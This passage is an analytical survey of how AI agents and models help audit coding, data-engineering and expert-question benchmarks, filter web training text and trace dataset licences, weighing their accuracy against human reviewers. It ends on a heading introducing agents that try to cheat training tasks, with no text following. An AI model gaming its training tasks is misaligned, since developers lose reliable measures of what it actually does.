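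GPT and Claude both flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that earlier human audits had marked as too strict, and 4 of the 94 tasks with good evidence of being sound. GPT by itself would have flagged 17 of those 94, so requiring both models to agree removed most of the false alarms. The tasks were clear cases, though, since human annotators had passed every sound task and at least 90 percent of the leading coding agents had solved each one. Aggarwal and Hu did not measure how well the judges do on borderline tasks.

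The pair flagged 117 problems across the whole benchmark. Among the 138 hard problems, OpenAI's engineers had found about 75 with tests that were too strict or went beyond the description. To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 failed solutions to flagged problems from the public leaderboard, all of which had failed only the tests of the new behaviour. Opus loosened the test requirements that the description didn't support, and 61 percent of the solutions passed when the researchers reran them.

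Some of the solutions that passed may have been wrong, since looser tests let more wrong programs through even if the original tests were not too strict. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus loosen one requirement in each of 79 problems that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed solutions then passed. Most of those came from five problems. In four of the five, the solutions that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. The difference between 61 and 29 percent supports the flags, but it is not fully independent evidence, because Opus was also one of the two judges.

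### Audits that covered all of SWE-bench Pro

Aggarwal and Hu ran the same two judges on SWE-bench Pro and flagged 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35 percent, for overly strict tests alone. That is more than the 249 that OpenAI's engineers called broken for any reason, but the 258 could all be among the 286 that OpenAI's filter flagged, so the filter may not have missed any. The judges also had a low threshold, flagging a task if one reasonable solution would fail, even if most developers would have written what the tests expect. More than half of the flagged tasks received only the milder of the two failing ratings. Together, the judges caught 35 of 45 SWE-bench Pro tasks already known to have overly strict tests. Their combined false-positive rate on this benchmark is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of tasks known to be sound.

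Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, also had engineers check what agents found in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark Scale AI created. After a round of automated checks and revisions, they audited all 731 tasks in two ways. In the artifact audit, an agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, four combinations of model and coding tool attempted every task, and a language model read each failed attempt to decide whether the model or the task caused the failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed. Dan and colleagues explain that some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

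Twenty-three contracted engineers then reviewed every flag and cited the file and line that supported each decision. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, so they at least partly confirmed a fault in roughly three quarters of the flagged tasks. More than half of the rejected cases were claims that the instruction gave away the solution. The engineers spent 404 hours on this work, or about two hours per flagged task. BenchGuard's developers spent only seconds on each unmatched flag, but they did not have to repair anything.

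If a task's tests were faulty, the engineers withdrew the task, and they never rewrote a test to match an instruction. If the instruction was faulty, one engineer corrected it and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the new text. The engineers kept the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. This checks a repair much more strictly than asking someone whether the new wording looks clear.

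A final review of the whole set then led to many more changes. In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66 percent of the benchmark. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, for example to stop a script from running hundreds of irrelevant tests, so the 66 percent shouldn't be read as the share of tasks that were broken in OpenAI's sense.

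The counts for unstated requirements are more informative about the agents. Flags from the two audits led to the repair or removal of 47 tasks whose tests required something the instruction left out. The final review added a missing requirement to 94 other tasks, at least 77 of which neither audit had flagged. If all these additions repaired real faults, the audits had found only about a third of the tasks with this problem. The true share may be higher, because most of the additions were short, such as an exact string or the order of a list, and reviewers may have made some as a precaution. Still, this is the best indication so far of how many faults remain among tasks that agents don't flag, which OpenAI's audit could not measure.

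Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, and every task was solved by at least one tested system, so none is impossible. Some could still have tests weak enough for incorrect solutions to pass. Scale AI also has an interest in keeping its benchmark in use, although the blind re-implementations give its repairs some support beyond the company's own claims.

Datacurve, whose benchmark DeepSWE competes with SWE-bench Pro, drew 30 tasks at random from both for an audit in May 2026. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether each attempt had really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24 percent of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong ones. DeepSWE's rates were 1.1 and 0.3 percent. Random sampling avoids the problem of the 445 tasks that nobody examined closely.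 But these rates count attempts rather than broken tasks, and a single strict test can reject many correct attempts. The rates also depend on the language model's verdicts being correct, and they come from a company whose own benchmark did well.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June. DeepSWE's instructions also have gaps. *TestJack* (2026) reports underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. It counts a prompt as underspecified if it omits a requirement that most of the models passing the task ignore, whereas OpenAI's category of the same name covers only omissions that the hidden tests enforce. In the two tasks examined in detail, every attempt had passed the official tests, so no model lost points because of the gap. Such faults are therefore compatible with Datacurve's low error rates.

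### ELT-Bench: people check an agent's diagnosis

The same division of labour has been useful outside ordinary programming. ELT-Bench has 100 tasks in which an AI agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse and transforms it into specified tables. A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 46 of the 203 tables correctly. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) investigated the 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables that failed grading. Those tables contained 660 columns that didn't match the expected values.

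For each task, a separate auditing agent running Claude Opus 4.5 received the description, the source data, the expected values and the failed program. It tried different interpretations of each column's description, running a database query for each, until one reproduced the expected values exactly. This worked for 630 columns, and a reader can compare the successful query with the failed program to see what went wrong. For the other 30 columns, the agent reported that no reasonable query gave the expected values. For example, one column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the expected values fit only users with a reputation of exactly 995, even though some users had more than 87,000.

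A data engineer read the analysis of every column and attributed 442 mismatches to the tested agent and 218 to the benchmark. In 156 of the 218, the grading script rejected an equivalent answer. For one column described as a growth rate, the tested agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba and the script accepted only 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Of the 81 tasks, 67 (82.7 percent) had at least one fault in the benchmark, but the tested agent also made real mistakes in 55 of those 67, so correcting the benchmark would not turn most of them into successes.

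Three other annotators classified a random sample of 50 columns and agreed closely on whether the benchmark or the tested agent was at fault (a kappa of 0.85). But they worked only from the auditing agent's reports and a set of instructions, so they could have agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The data engineer found no report whose central diagnosis needed correcting, but also started from the reports, whereas OpenAI's engineers had started with the task itself.

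Zanoli and colleagues rewrote the grading script to accept equivalent formats, then tested it with three engineers who hadn't seen the reports. The engineers compared pairs of columns without knowing how either script had graded them. In all 20 sampled cases where the new script had overturned a rejection, the majority judged the two columns equivalent. Of 15 columns that both scripts rejected, the engineers considered 7 equivalent, so the new script may still be too strict, though the paper's figures for those 15 columns are inconsistent.

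The new script alone raised the number of correct tables from 46 to 61, and also removing the 30 columns that no query could reproduce brought it to 66. The audit covered only mismatches, so it could find faults that had lowered the score but not wrong columns that the old script had accepted. Zanoli and colleagues left 32 ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they think a capable agent should be able to handle unclear requests. OpenAI would count a similar gap as a fault if nobody could reasonably infer the missing detail.

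The 30 columns provide the most direct comparison between the auditing agent and people. Before accepting the agent's corrected values for them, Zanoli and colleagues had three data engineers write their own queries from the description and the source data, without seeing the agent's proposals or the original answers. On average, an engineer's result matched the agent's for only 36.7 percent of the columns and another engineer's for only 57.8 percent. For six columns, all three engineers gave different answers. The agent was right that the columns were unusable, but neither it nor the engineers could establish the correct values, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns.

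## Expert-level questions: agents flag errors and specialists decide

The engineers who checked ELT-Bench could query the data themselves, but reviewers of the hardest academic benchmarks often have no quick way to check an answer, because a single question can take a specialist days. Since 2025, auditors have used language models to look for errors in two of these benchmarks, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. They found many errors that the original human reviewers had let through, and then had to decide who could confirm them.

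### FrontierMath: from 1 error in 20 to 42 percent

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and a script compares that answer with the reference answer.

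In the original human checks described in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The paper compares this to the error rate of ImageNet, where the first count had also missed most of the errors.

A random subsample avoids bias in the choice of problems, but the estimate still depends on how many errors the reviewers can find. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. A reviewer who doesn't solve it independently has to follow the author's solution and may accept its mistakes.

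Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a slightly higher estimate of 7 percent for the original release, with known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems. Epoch used these figures to estimate how much of Tiers 1 to 3 was beyond the models of the time. Models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once, and Epoch guessed that further attempts would raise the total to at most 70 percent. It allowed 10 percent for errors, which it considered cautious, and concluded that the remaining 20 percent was probably out of reach. But if many more problems had wrong reference answers, models may have been able to solve some of that 20 percent without getting credit.

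Some errors were found one at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grading script, and regrading showed that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. The other problem was stated incorrectly. Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points, because the private Tier 4 set had only 48 problems. Epoch also corrected a public sample problem that several models had been answering correctly as written.

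Epoch then had AI help examine the whole benchmark. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed them thoroughly. Version 2 followed on 12 June, with the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*:

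| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrections and removals affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 percent. If the same share had errors in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the errors. The comparison is rough because the benchmark grew after the first review and version 2 may include corrections that the first reviewers would have thought unnecessary. Even if only half of the 147 errors were serious, the second reviewers would have caught about one in four.

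The accuracy of the AI-assisted review is harder to estimate. A third of 350 is about 117, roughly 30 fewer than the number of problems Epoch finally changed. The difference may be because people found errors in unflagged problems, the AI-assisted review continued after May, or version 2 also corrects errors that were not fatal. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gave separate totals for people and agents, but Epoch's notices do not. They also give no count of rejected flags, so the review's precision is unknown.

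In the notices, Epoch also does not name the model or describe its tools and instructions. It does not say how many mathematicians took part, whether the problems' original authors were among them, or whether anyone re-examined the unflagged problems. The choice of model matters because OpenAI funded the benchmark, has access to part of it, and has its models tested on it.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator page that relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Both results are to be expected, because when a reference answer is wrong, all the models that can solve the problem lose the same point. The error therefore lowers their scores more than it changes their order.

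### Humanity's Last Exam: a selection rule that favours errors

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Before each question was submitted, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to reviewers with graduate degrees. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and trained reviewers then approved the final set.

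The first step makes the benchmark difficult, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950. The rule rejects 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that solves one correctly gives an answer that differs from the official one and is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 percent.

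The reviewers could have removed these questions but had little time to find them. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The Decoder's article covers an audit by FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for scientific research. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes the method in more detail. FutureHouse used Crow, an agent that searches scientific papers, and independent subject experts to examine the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. For the other 20 percent, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. Ríos attributes the high error rate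 to the rule that models had to fail each question.

These figures are the joint result of the agent and the experts, so they don't measure Crow's accuracy. The literature is also an imperfect standard for this benchmark, because Phan and colleagues accepted questions based on unpublished research, and an official answer could contradict the published literature and still be right. The organisers held a public review after the benchmark's release to collect corrections, and they estimated in their paper how often experts disagree about the answers.

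*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team at Alibaba, examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the problem, the official answer and the author's written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times. If strong models kept failing, experts could take another look, but agreement among the models did not count as proof that an answer was right. Internal experts then made the decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

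When a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. Models could suggest others, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 are "uncertain", and each has a label for the kind of expertise needed to settle it.

The 73 percent of questions that were not accepted unchanged were not all wrong. A question needed positive evidence that it was sound to be accepted unchanged, so one that nobody was qualified to judge was classed as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the written solution, which is not used in scoring, and others had minor faults. In computer science, 94.6 percent of the faults in problem statements were errors of notation or terminology.

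The score changes allow a better comparison with FutureHouse. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. On questions where they had revised the problem or the official answer, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. Across all text-only questions, it rose by 10 points. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 10/38, or 26 percent, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models compared gives 24 to 29 percent.

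Roughly a quarter of the questions had a repairable fault in the problem or the official answer, which is close to FutureHouse's 29 percent. The agreement is partly luck, since FutureHouse covered two subjects and counted contradictions with the literature, whereas Zhai and colleagues covered every subject and counted whatever their experts changed. Both audits left many questions undecided. FutureHouse's estimate would rise to about 50 percent if all the ambiguous answers were wrong, and Zhai and colleagues' estimate to about 54 percent if all the uncertain questions were faulty.

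Which questions stayed uncertain depended heavily on which experts were available. The repairs covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among questions that had not passed unchanged, experts marked about three quarters of the written solutions in engineering and the humanities as uncertain and almost none as invalid. In mathematics, they marked about two thirds as invalid. Errors are easier to prove in mathematics, so the difference probably doesn't mean that its solutions were worse.

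The higher scores are only weak evidence that the corrections are right. The models that suggested corrections had access to earlier model answers. If this moved the official answers towards the answers models tend to give, scores would rise even where the models were wrong. Alibaba also makes Qwen3-Max, one of the tested models, though that model gained about as much as its competitors. As with FrontierMath, the ranking of the seven models hardly changed. The only difference was that two models were no longer tied.

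### Omni-MATH: graders that overlooked the faults

In both of these audits, people used models to look for errors, but models that grade answers can overlook obvious ones. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematical olympiad problems. A PhD-level mathematician read every problem statement twice. Of the problems, 647 needed edits, and 247 were unsuitable for automatic grading against a reference answer. The 247 included 61 that had originally come with an image, 115 that asked for a proof, 54 that asked for an estimate and 25 that were beyond repair, with some in more than one group.

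GPT-5 attempted the problems, and two other models, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, graded its answers. One problem is to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the dataset has no figure. GPT-5's reply was a request for the figure, which Omni-Judge marked wrong because the reference answer is 23. GPT-5 flagged missing information in 28 of the 61 image problems, and people confirmed that it was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both graders also marked many good estimates wrong, including one that would have earned 18.44 of the 20 points available in the contest.

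The graders' job was to compare an answer with the reference, and GPT-5 mini was told to assume that the reference was correct, so the experiment did not test auditing. An auditing agent is told to question the reference and might well have caught the same faults. GPT-5 noticed the missing figures by trying to solve the problems. Developers therefore can't rely on a grading model to report a broken problem, but they can search the tested models' answers for complaints.

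Disagreements between the graders also revealed flaws in the dataset. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers to the problems that had passed the manual check, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the dataset was at fault. Eleven problems had wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the earlier check had not covered. The other three had ambiguous statements, which became clear only when someone tried to solve the problems. The 14 percent applies only to disputed answers, so the rate across the whole dataset could be much lower.

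### Deciding when the reviewer knows less than the agent

One of the 14 faulty problems asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that the reference is incomplete, but finding the complete answer takes harder mathematics. GPT-5 had answered that the solutions are all the pairs with *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1), and Ballon and colleagues confirmed this with the help of several language models.

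An agent that flags a reference answer often claims both that the answer is wrong and that a particular other answer is right. A reviewer needs to confirm only the first claim to remove the problem, but must confirm both to correct it. In FrontierMath, Epoch removed 5 of the 128 problems it changed in Tiers 1 to 3, but 7 of the 19 it changed in Tier 4. Epoch gives no reasons for the removals, but the higher share in Tier 4 is what one would expect if reviewers often couldn't establish the right answers to research-level problems.

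**Running a computation** is often the easiest check. In another disputed Omni-MATH case, the reference answer was the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, while GPT-5 gave *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. For *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, both formulas give 1, 2, 4 and 7. A program could compare thousands of values in seconds, and one mismatch would show that GPT-5 was wrong. But the mathematicians still needed a proof, because matching values can't show that the formulas agree for every *n*.

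Computation can also expose errors in science questions. Zhai and colleagues describe a chemistry question whose incorrect molecular masses made its own equation impossible to satisfy. A reviewer can confirm this without specialist knowledge of the molecule, although choosing the right masses requires some chemistry. The reviewer must also check that the agent's program answers the question as written, because the agent may have misread it and correctly calculated the wrong quantity.

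Checking a derivation is usually easier than finding one, so a reviewer can sometimes confirm an answer they could not have worked out. But every question in Humanity's Last Exam came with a detailed solution and passed review, and among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept unchanged, more solutions were invalid than valid. A reviewer with a few minutes to read an agent's polished derivation could easily accept an invalid one too.

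Proof software can take over part of this work. For a separate set of 68 mathematical problems, FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People then have to check only that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement settles a different problem. A Google project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch directed AI to translate the other 18. Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

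Answers to biology and chemistry questions often can't be checked with anything like a proof. An agent such as Crow can find relevant papers, but an expert has to judge whether the conditions in those papers match the ones in the question. FutureHouse classed 20 percent of answers as ambiguous, which suggests that this judgment can be hard even for a specialist.

**Asking the original author** can settle what a question was supposed to mean. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used as both draft and target. The official answer was less than 1, because graphics processors run the draft and target calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which follows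 from the formula for the acceptance rate, min(1, *P*<sub>target</sub>/*P*<sub>draft</sub>), when the two probabilities are equal.

Zhai and colleagues think the original answer confuses theory with engineering. But an engineer testing a real system could defend it, and the question's author could have explained which situation it was about. Authors are less reliable judges of whether their answers are correct, since any mistakes are their own. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam also had a stake in getting their questions accepted, which brought co-authorship of the paper and a chance at prizes of $500 or $5,000. So it makes sense to ask the author what the question means and someone else whether the answer is right.

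**Removing the item** is an option when the other checks fail. Zhai and colleagues' "uncertain" label is milder, because a specialist can still settle the question later. Both options keep doubtful answers from distorting scores, but the questions reviewers can't settle are probably among the hardest. Removing them makes the benchmark easier and limits it to what the available reviewers can verify, which makes it less useful for measuring models that know more than those reviewers.

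Reviewers could keep more of these questions by accepting an answer whenever several models agree on it, but the benchmark would then partly measure agreement with those models. Ballon and colleagues asked five models about the two formulas, including GPT-5, whose answer was in dispute. GPT-5's agreement with itself was no reason to accept the answer, so the case depended on the proof.

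## Training data: line-by-line filtering and licence tracing

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, few enough for experts to debate individual answers. FineWeb, a public collection of English web text for training language models, has 15 trillion tokens. Even a sample 1/1,500 of that size has 15 million documents, and a person who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than 40 working years.

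Models are faster, but they are expensive at this scale. BenchGuard's five-model audit of BIXBench cost about 29 cents per task. At that price per document, auditing the sample would cost about $4.3 million and auditing all of FineWeb about $6.5 billion. The cheapest of the five models cost about one cent per task, which would still come to about $225 million for the full collection. These figures are rough because web pages and benchmark tasks differ in length, but they explain why developers don't audit raw text this way. Instead, a strong model labels a sample, a much smaller model learns to imitate its labels, and the smaller model processes the whole corpus. Developers can afford agents only when there are few items to investigate or when a cheaper filter has already picked out the cases.

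An auditing agent also has less to check web text against. In a benchmark task, it can look for contradictions between the instruction and the tests, but a line from a web page has no reference solution, so whether the line is faulty depends on what the developers want their model to learn.

### FinerWeb-10BT: copying a model's judgment

Simple rules had already removed a lot of bad text from FineWeb. One rule discards a document if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, a threshold chosen after extensive manual testing. Such rules take little compute but are imprecise. A rule in another collection deletes every line containing "javascript", which catches leftover browser warnings but can also catch a useful sentence about programming.

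In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) looked for bad lines that the rules had missed. They had GPT-4o mini read 20,000 documents from the 15-million-document sample, up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. The model labelled each line "clean" or described what was wrong with it, either reusing an earlier description or writing a new one. After 328,472 lines, it had produced 547 descriptions of bad text.

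The researchers then checked the descriptions instead of the individual lines. GPT-4o mini had used 142 of them only once, and the researchers reclassified those lines as clean. For each remaining description, they read a sample of lines, and if most were good, they reclassified every line with that description. This restored 8,924 lines, about one in six of those the model had flagged. A few people could correct thousands of decisions this way, but a good line stayed flagged if most others with the same description were bad.

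That left 14 percent of the lines labelled low-quality. Another model, o1-preview, sorted the remaining descriptions into eight groups, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. Adding "clean" made nine categories.

To scale up, Henriksson and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model suited to classification, on 70 percent of the labelled lines. They tested it on another 20 percent:

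| Type of low-quality line | Share of all lines | Share that the small model passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.0% | 28% |
| Bibliographical references | 2.7% | 14% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.2% | 25% |
| Contact details | 1.2% | 18% |
| Navigation menus and buttons | 1.0% | 26% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.0% | 25% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.9% | 23% |
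| Offensive content | 0.7% | 39% |

The small model also rejected 9 percent of the clean lines. It had less information than GPT-4o mini because it saw each line without the lines around it. Whether a line is offensive often depends on that context, though references are easy to recognise from their format.

These rates measure how well the small model copied GPT-4o mini's corrected labels, so a copied error counts as correct. To check the labels, two people reviewed 726 lines from 50 documents. Their agreement with GPT-4o mini on whether a line was clean gave kappas of 0.78 and 0.67. They saw GPT-4o mini's label before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. Since they judged the same labels but got different kappas, they must have disagreed with each other on some lines. GPT-4o mini also gave some odd labels, such as sometimes flagging "shut up" as toxic.

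To filter the text, the small model scored each line from 0 to 1, an estimate of the probability that the line was clean. The line "We aim to make the ceremony an enjoyable celebration" scored 0.97, and a bank's copyright notice scored 0.005. Removing lines that scored below 0.5 cut the text by 8 percent, and removing those below 0.9 cut it by 25 percent.

These figures put upper limits on the filters' accuracy. If 14 percent of all lines are bad, as in the labelled sample, at least 11 of every 25 lines that the strict filter removed were good, even if it caught every bad line. Its precision was therefore at most about 55 percent. On the same assumption, the mild filter removed so few lines that its recall was at most about 58 percent. Henriksson and colleagues say they would rather keep bad lines than delete good ones, but the strict filter errs towards deleting good ones.

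### What a better trained model can show

Henriksson and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, five times on the original text and five times on each filtered version. During training, they measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Guessing would give 25 percent. Models trained on either filtered version reached about 31 percent, slightly more than those trained on the original text. They also matched the best score of the original-text models about 6,000 steps earlier, in 32 percent less training time. The paper gives the final gain as 0.1 points, but the accuracies in its graph run only from 0.24 to 0.31, so the gain must be much smaller on that scale.

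The gain persisted across the repeated runs, so filtering probably did help on this test. But the gain is only weak evidence that the filter was right about any particular line. The strict filter removed 17 percent more of the text than the mild one, or roughly 40 million lines, and the results were almost the same, so we can't use this test to work out how many of those deletions were mistakes.

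HellaSwag is also a poor test for the mistakes this filter was likely to make. It tests how well a model continues everyday descriptions, and a model that had seen fewer citations, specifications and legal notices could do that just as well but still be worse at reading a contract. Henriksson and colleagues themselves say a good model should recognise things like copyright notices and phone numbers.

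They also did not compare their filters with random deletion, leaving that comparison for future work. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with less text saw some of it twice. Deleting the same amount at random would show how much of the result came from that repetition and how much from the choice of lines.

Good text that a filter deletes usually disappears unread, whereas bad text left in the corpus may be found later, when someone reads the data or notices odd behaviour in the model. Henriksson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by publishing the text with its scores, so others can choose a different threshold or read what the filter would delete. The most direct check would be to have people judge a random sample of the deleted lines without knowing their scores.

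### Following a dataset back to its sources

An auditor looking for legal problems can often examine each dataset as a whole, which leaves thousands of items to check instead of billions. Using an agent is affordable at that scale. The agent also has plenty to investigate, because people often build datasets out of older ones and lose track of the licence terms.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the origins of popular datasets with the help of legal experts. It found that more than 70 percent of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences it analysed, 66 percent were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and that category was often more permissive.

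Later audits found similar gaps. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 2.3 percent of Hugging Face datasets include the full licence text and required notices, compared with 74.2 percent of applications on GitHub. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to the applications built on them. Permissive licences stayed in place 95.1 percent of the time, but each type of licence that imposes obligations stayed in place less than 7 percent of the time. An auditor who reads only the application's licence will therefore miss most of the restrictions.

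Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, describe an agent that does the tracing. LG AI Research built the agent, AutoCompliance, and publishes its assessments in a database called NEXUS. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts at the dataset's web page and searches for related pages and licence documents.
2. It reads them to extract the licence terms and a list of everything that went into the dataset, including other datasets, websites, software and AI models.
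3. It scores the dataset from 1 to 5 on 18 criteria, such as permission to use the data commercially, permission to modify it, and whether it contains personal information.
4. It repeats these steps for each source, and for the sources of each source, until it finds no more.
5. On each criterion, it gives the dataset the lowest score found anywhere in the chain.

If *s*ₖ(*u*) is the score of source *u* on criterion *k*, the final score of dataset *d* is

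*S*ₖ(*d*) = min *s*ₖ(*u*),

where the minimum covers the dataset itself and all its direct and indirect sources. The scores then determine a class. Class A means that commercial use is generally acceptable, B that the data is suitable for internal research, and C that nobody should use it.

A dataset that contains no personal information and has a licence permitting commercial use would be in class A by itself. If one of its sources contains personal information and prohibits commercial use, the dataset inherits both low scores and drops to a lower class. Restrictions can also come from an AI model that generated some of the text, because the terms for models such as GPT and Llama restrict the use of their output to develop competing models.

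### How the agent compared with lawyers

Kim and colleagues tested the agent on 216 datasets drawn at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts produced an answer key by looking up each dataset's sources and licence terms, then pooling and discussing their answers. For comparison, five lawyers with at least 20 hours of training in such tasks divided the same datasets among themselves.

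| | Accuracy on sources | Accuracy on licence terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 81.0% | 95.8% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyer | 64.2% | 87.7% | 40 minutes | $207 |

Accuracy here is the number of correct items the agent finds, divided by the number of distinct items in the agent's answer and the answer key combined. If a dataset has four sources and the agent names three of them plus a wrong one, it scores 3/5, or 60 percent, because both the omission and the false addition lower the score. The September 2024 versions of two general products with web access, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, scored between 22 and 40 percent.

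The agent did much better than the lawyers, but each lawyer worked alone and was measured against an answer key that a group had discussed. LG AI Research also ran the test on its own product. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covered only finding the sources and licences, not the scores that decide whether a dataset is usable. *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring part of the agent learned from examples that lawyers had labelled. The accuracy of its scoring on new cases matters at least as much as the accuracy of the search.

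The 29 cents covers only the computer rental. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* adds that licensed attorneys check all the findings and that the company can't guarantee complete accuracy. If this check took a tenth as long as a full review, it would cost about $21 at the lawyers' rate, roughly 70 times as much as the computer rental. A lawyer can quickly confirm a source by opening the page the agent cites, but finding a source the agent missed means repeating the slow search that the agent was supposed to replace.

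### Why only 605 datasets passed

Kim and colleagues then ran the agent on 3,612 datasets. Tracing their sources brought the total to 17,429 entities. Of the datasets, 2,852 had licences of their own that allowed commercial use. Once the agent took their sources into account, only 605 of these, or 21 percent, still qualified.

The other 2,247 aren't necessarily illegal to use. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 entities, and a manual review indicated that most of the missing terms weren't available online. Under the scoring rules, a dataset with an unclear licence can't be in class A. Many of the 2,247 may therefore have failed because nobody had documented permission, and some might be usable under exceptions such as fair use in the United States.

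The rule of taking the lowest score also makes the result sensitive to single mistakes. If the agent wrongly gave a disqualifying score to 2 percent of sources, independently of one another, a dataset with 20 sources would have about a one in three chance of failing by mistake. If the agent misses a source, the dataset may wrongly pass, because the agent can also miss restrictions on that source and on everything further back in the chain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors propagate this way and that their scores don't take uncertainty into account. For a company deciding whether to use a dataset, the most useful output may be the source with the lowest score, because a lawyer can check that one first.

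### Agents that try to cheat training tasks

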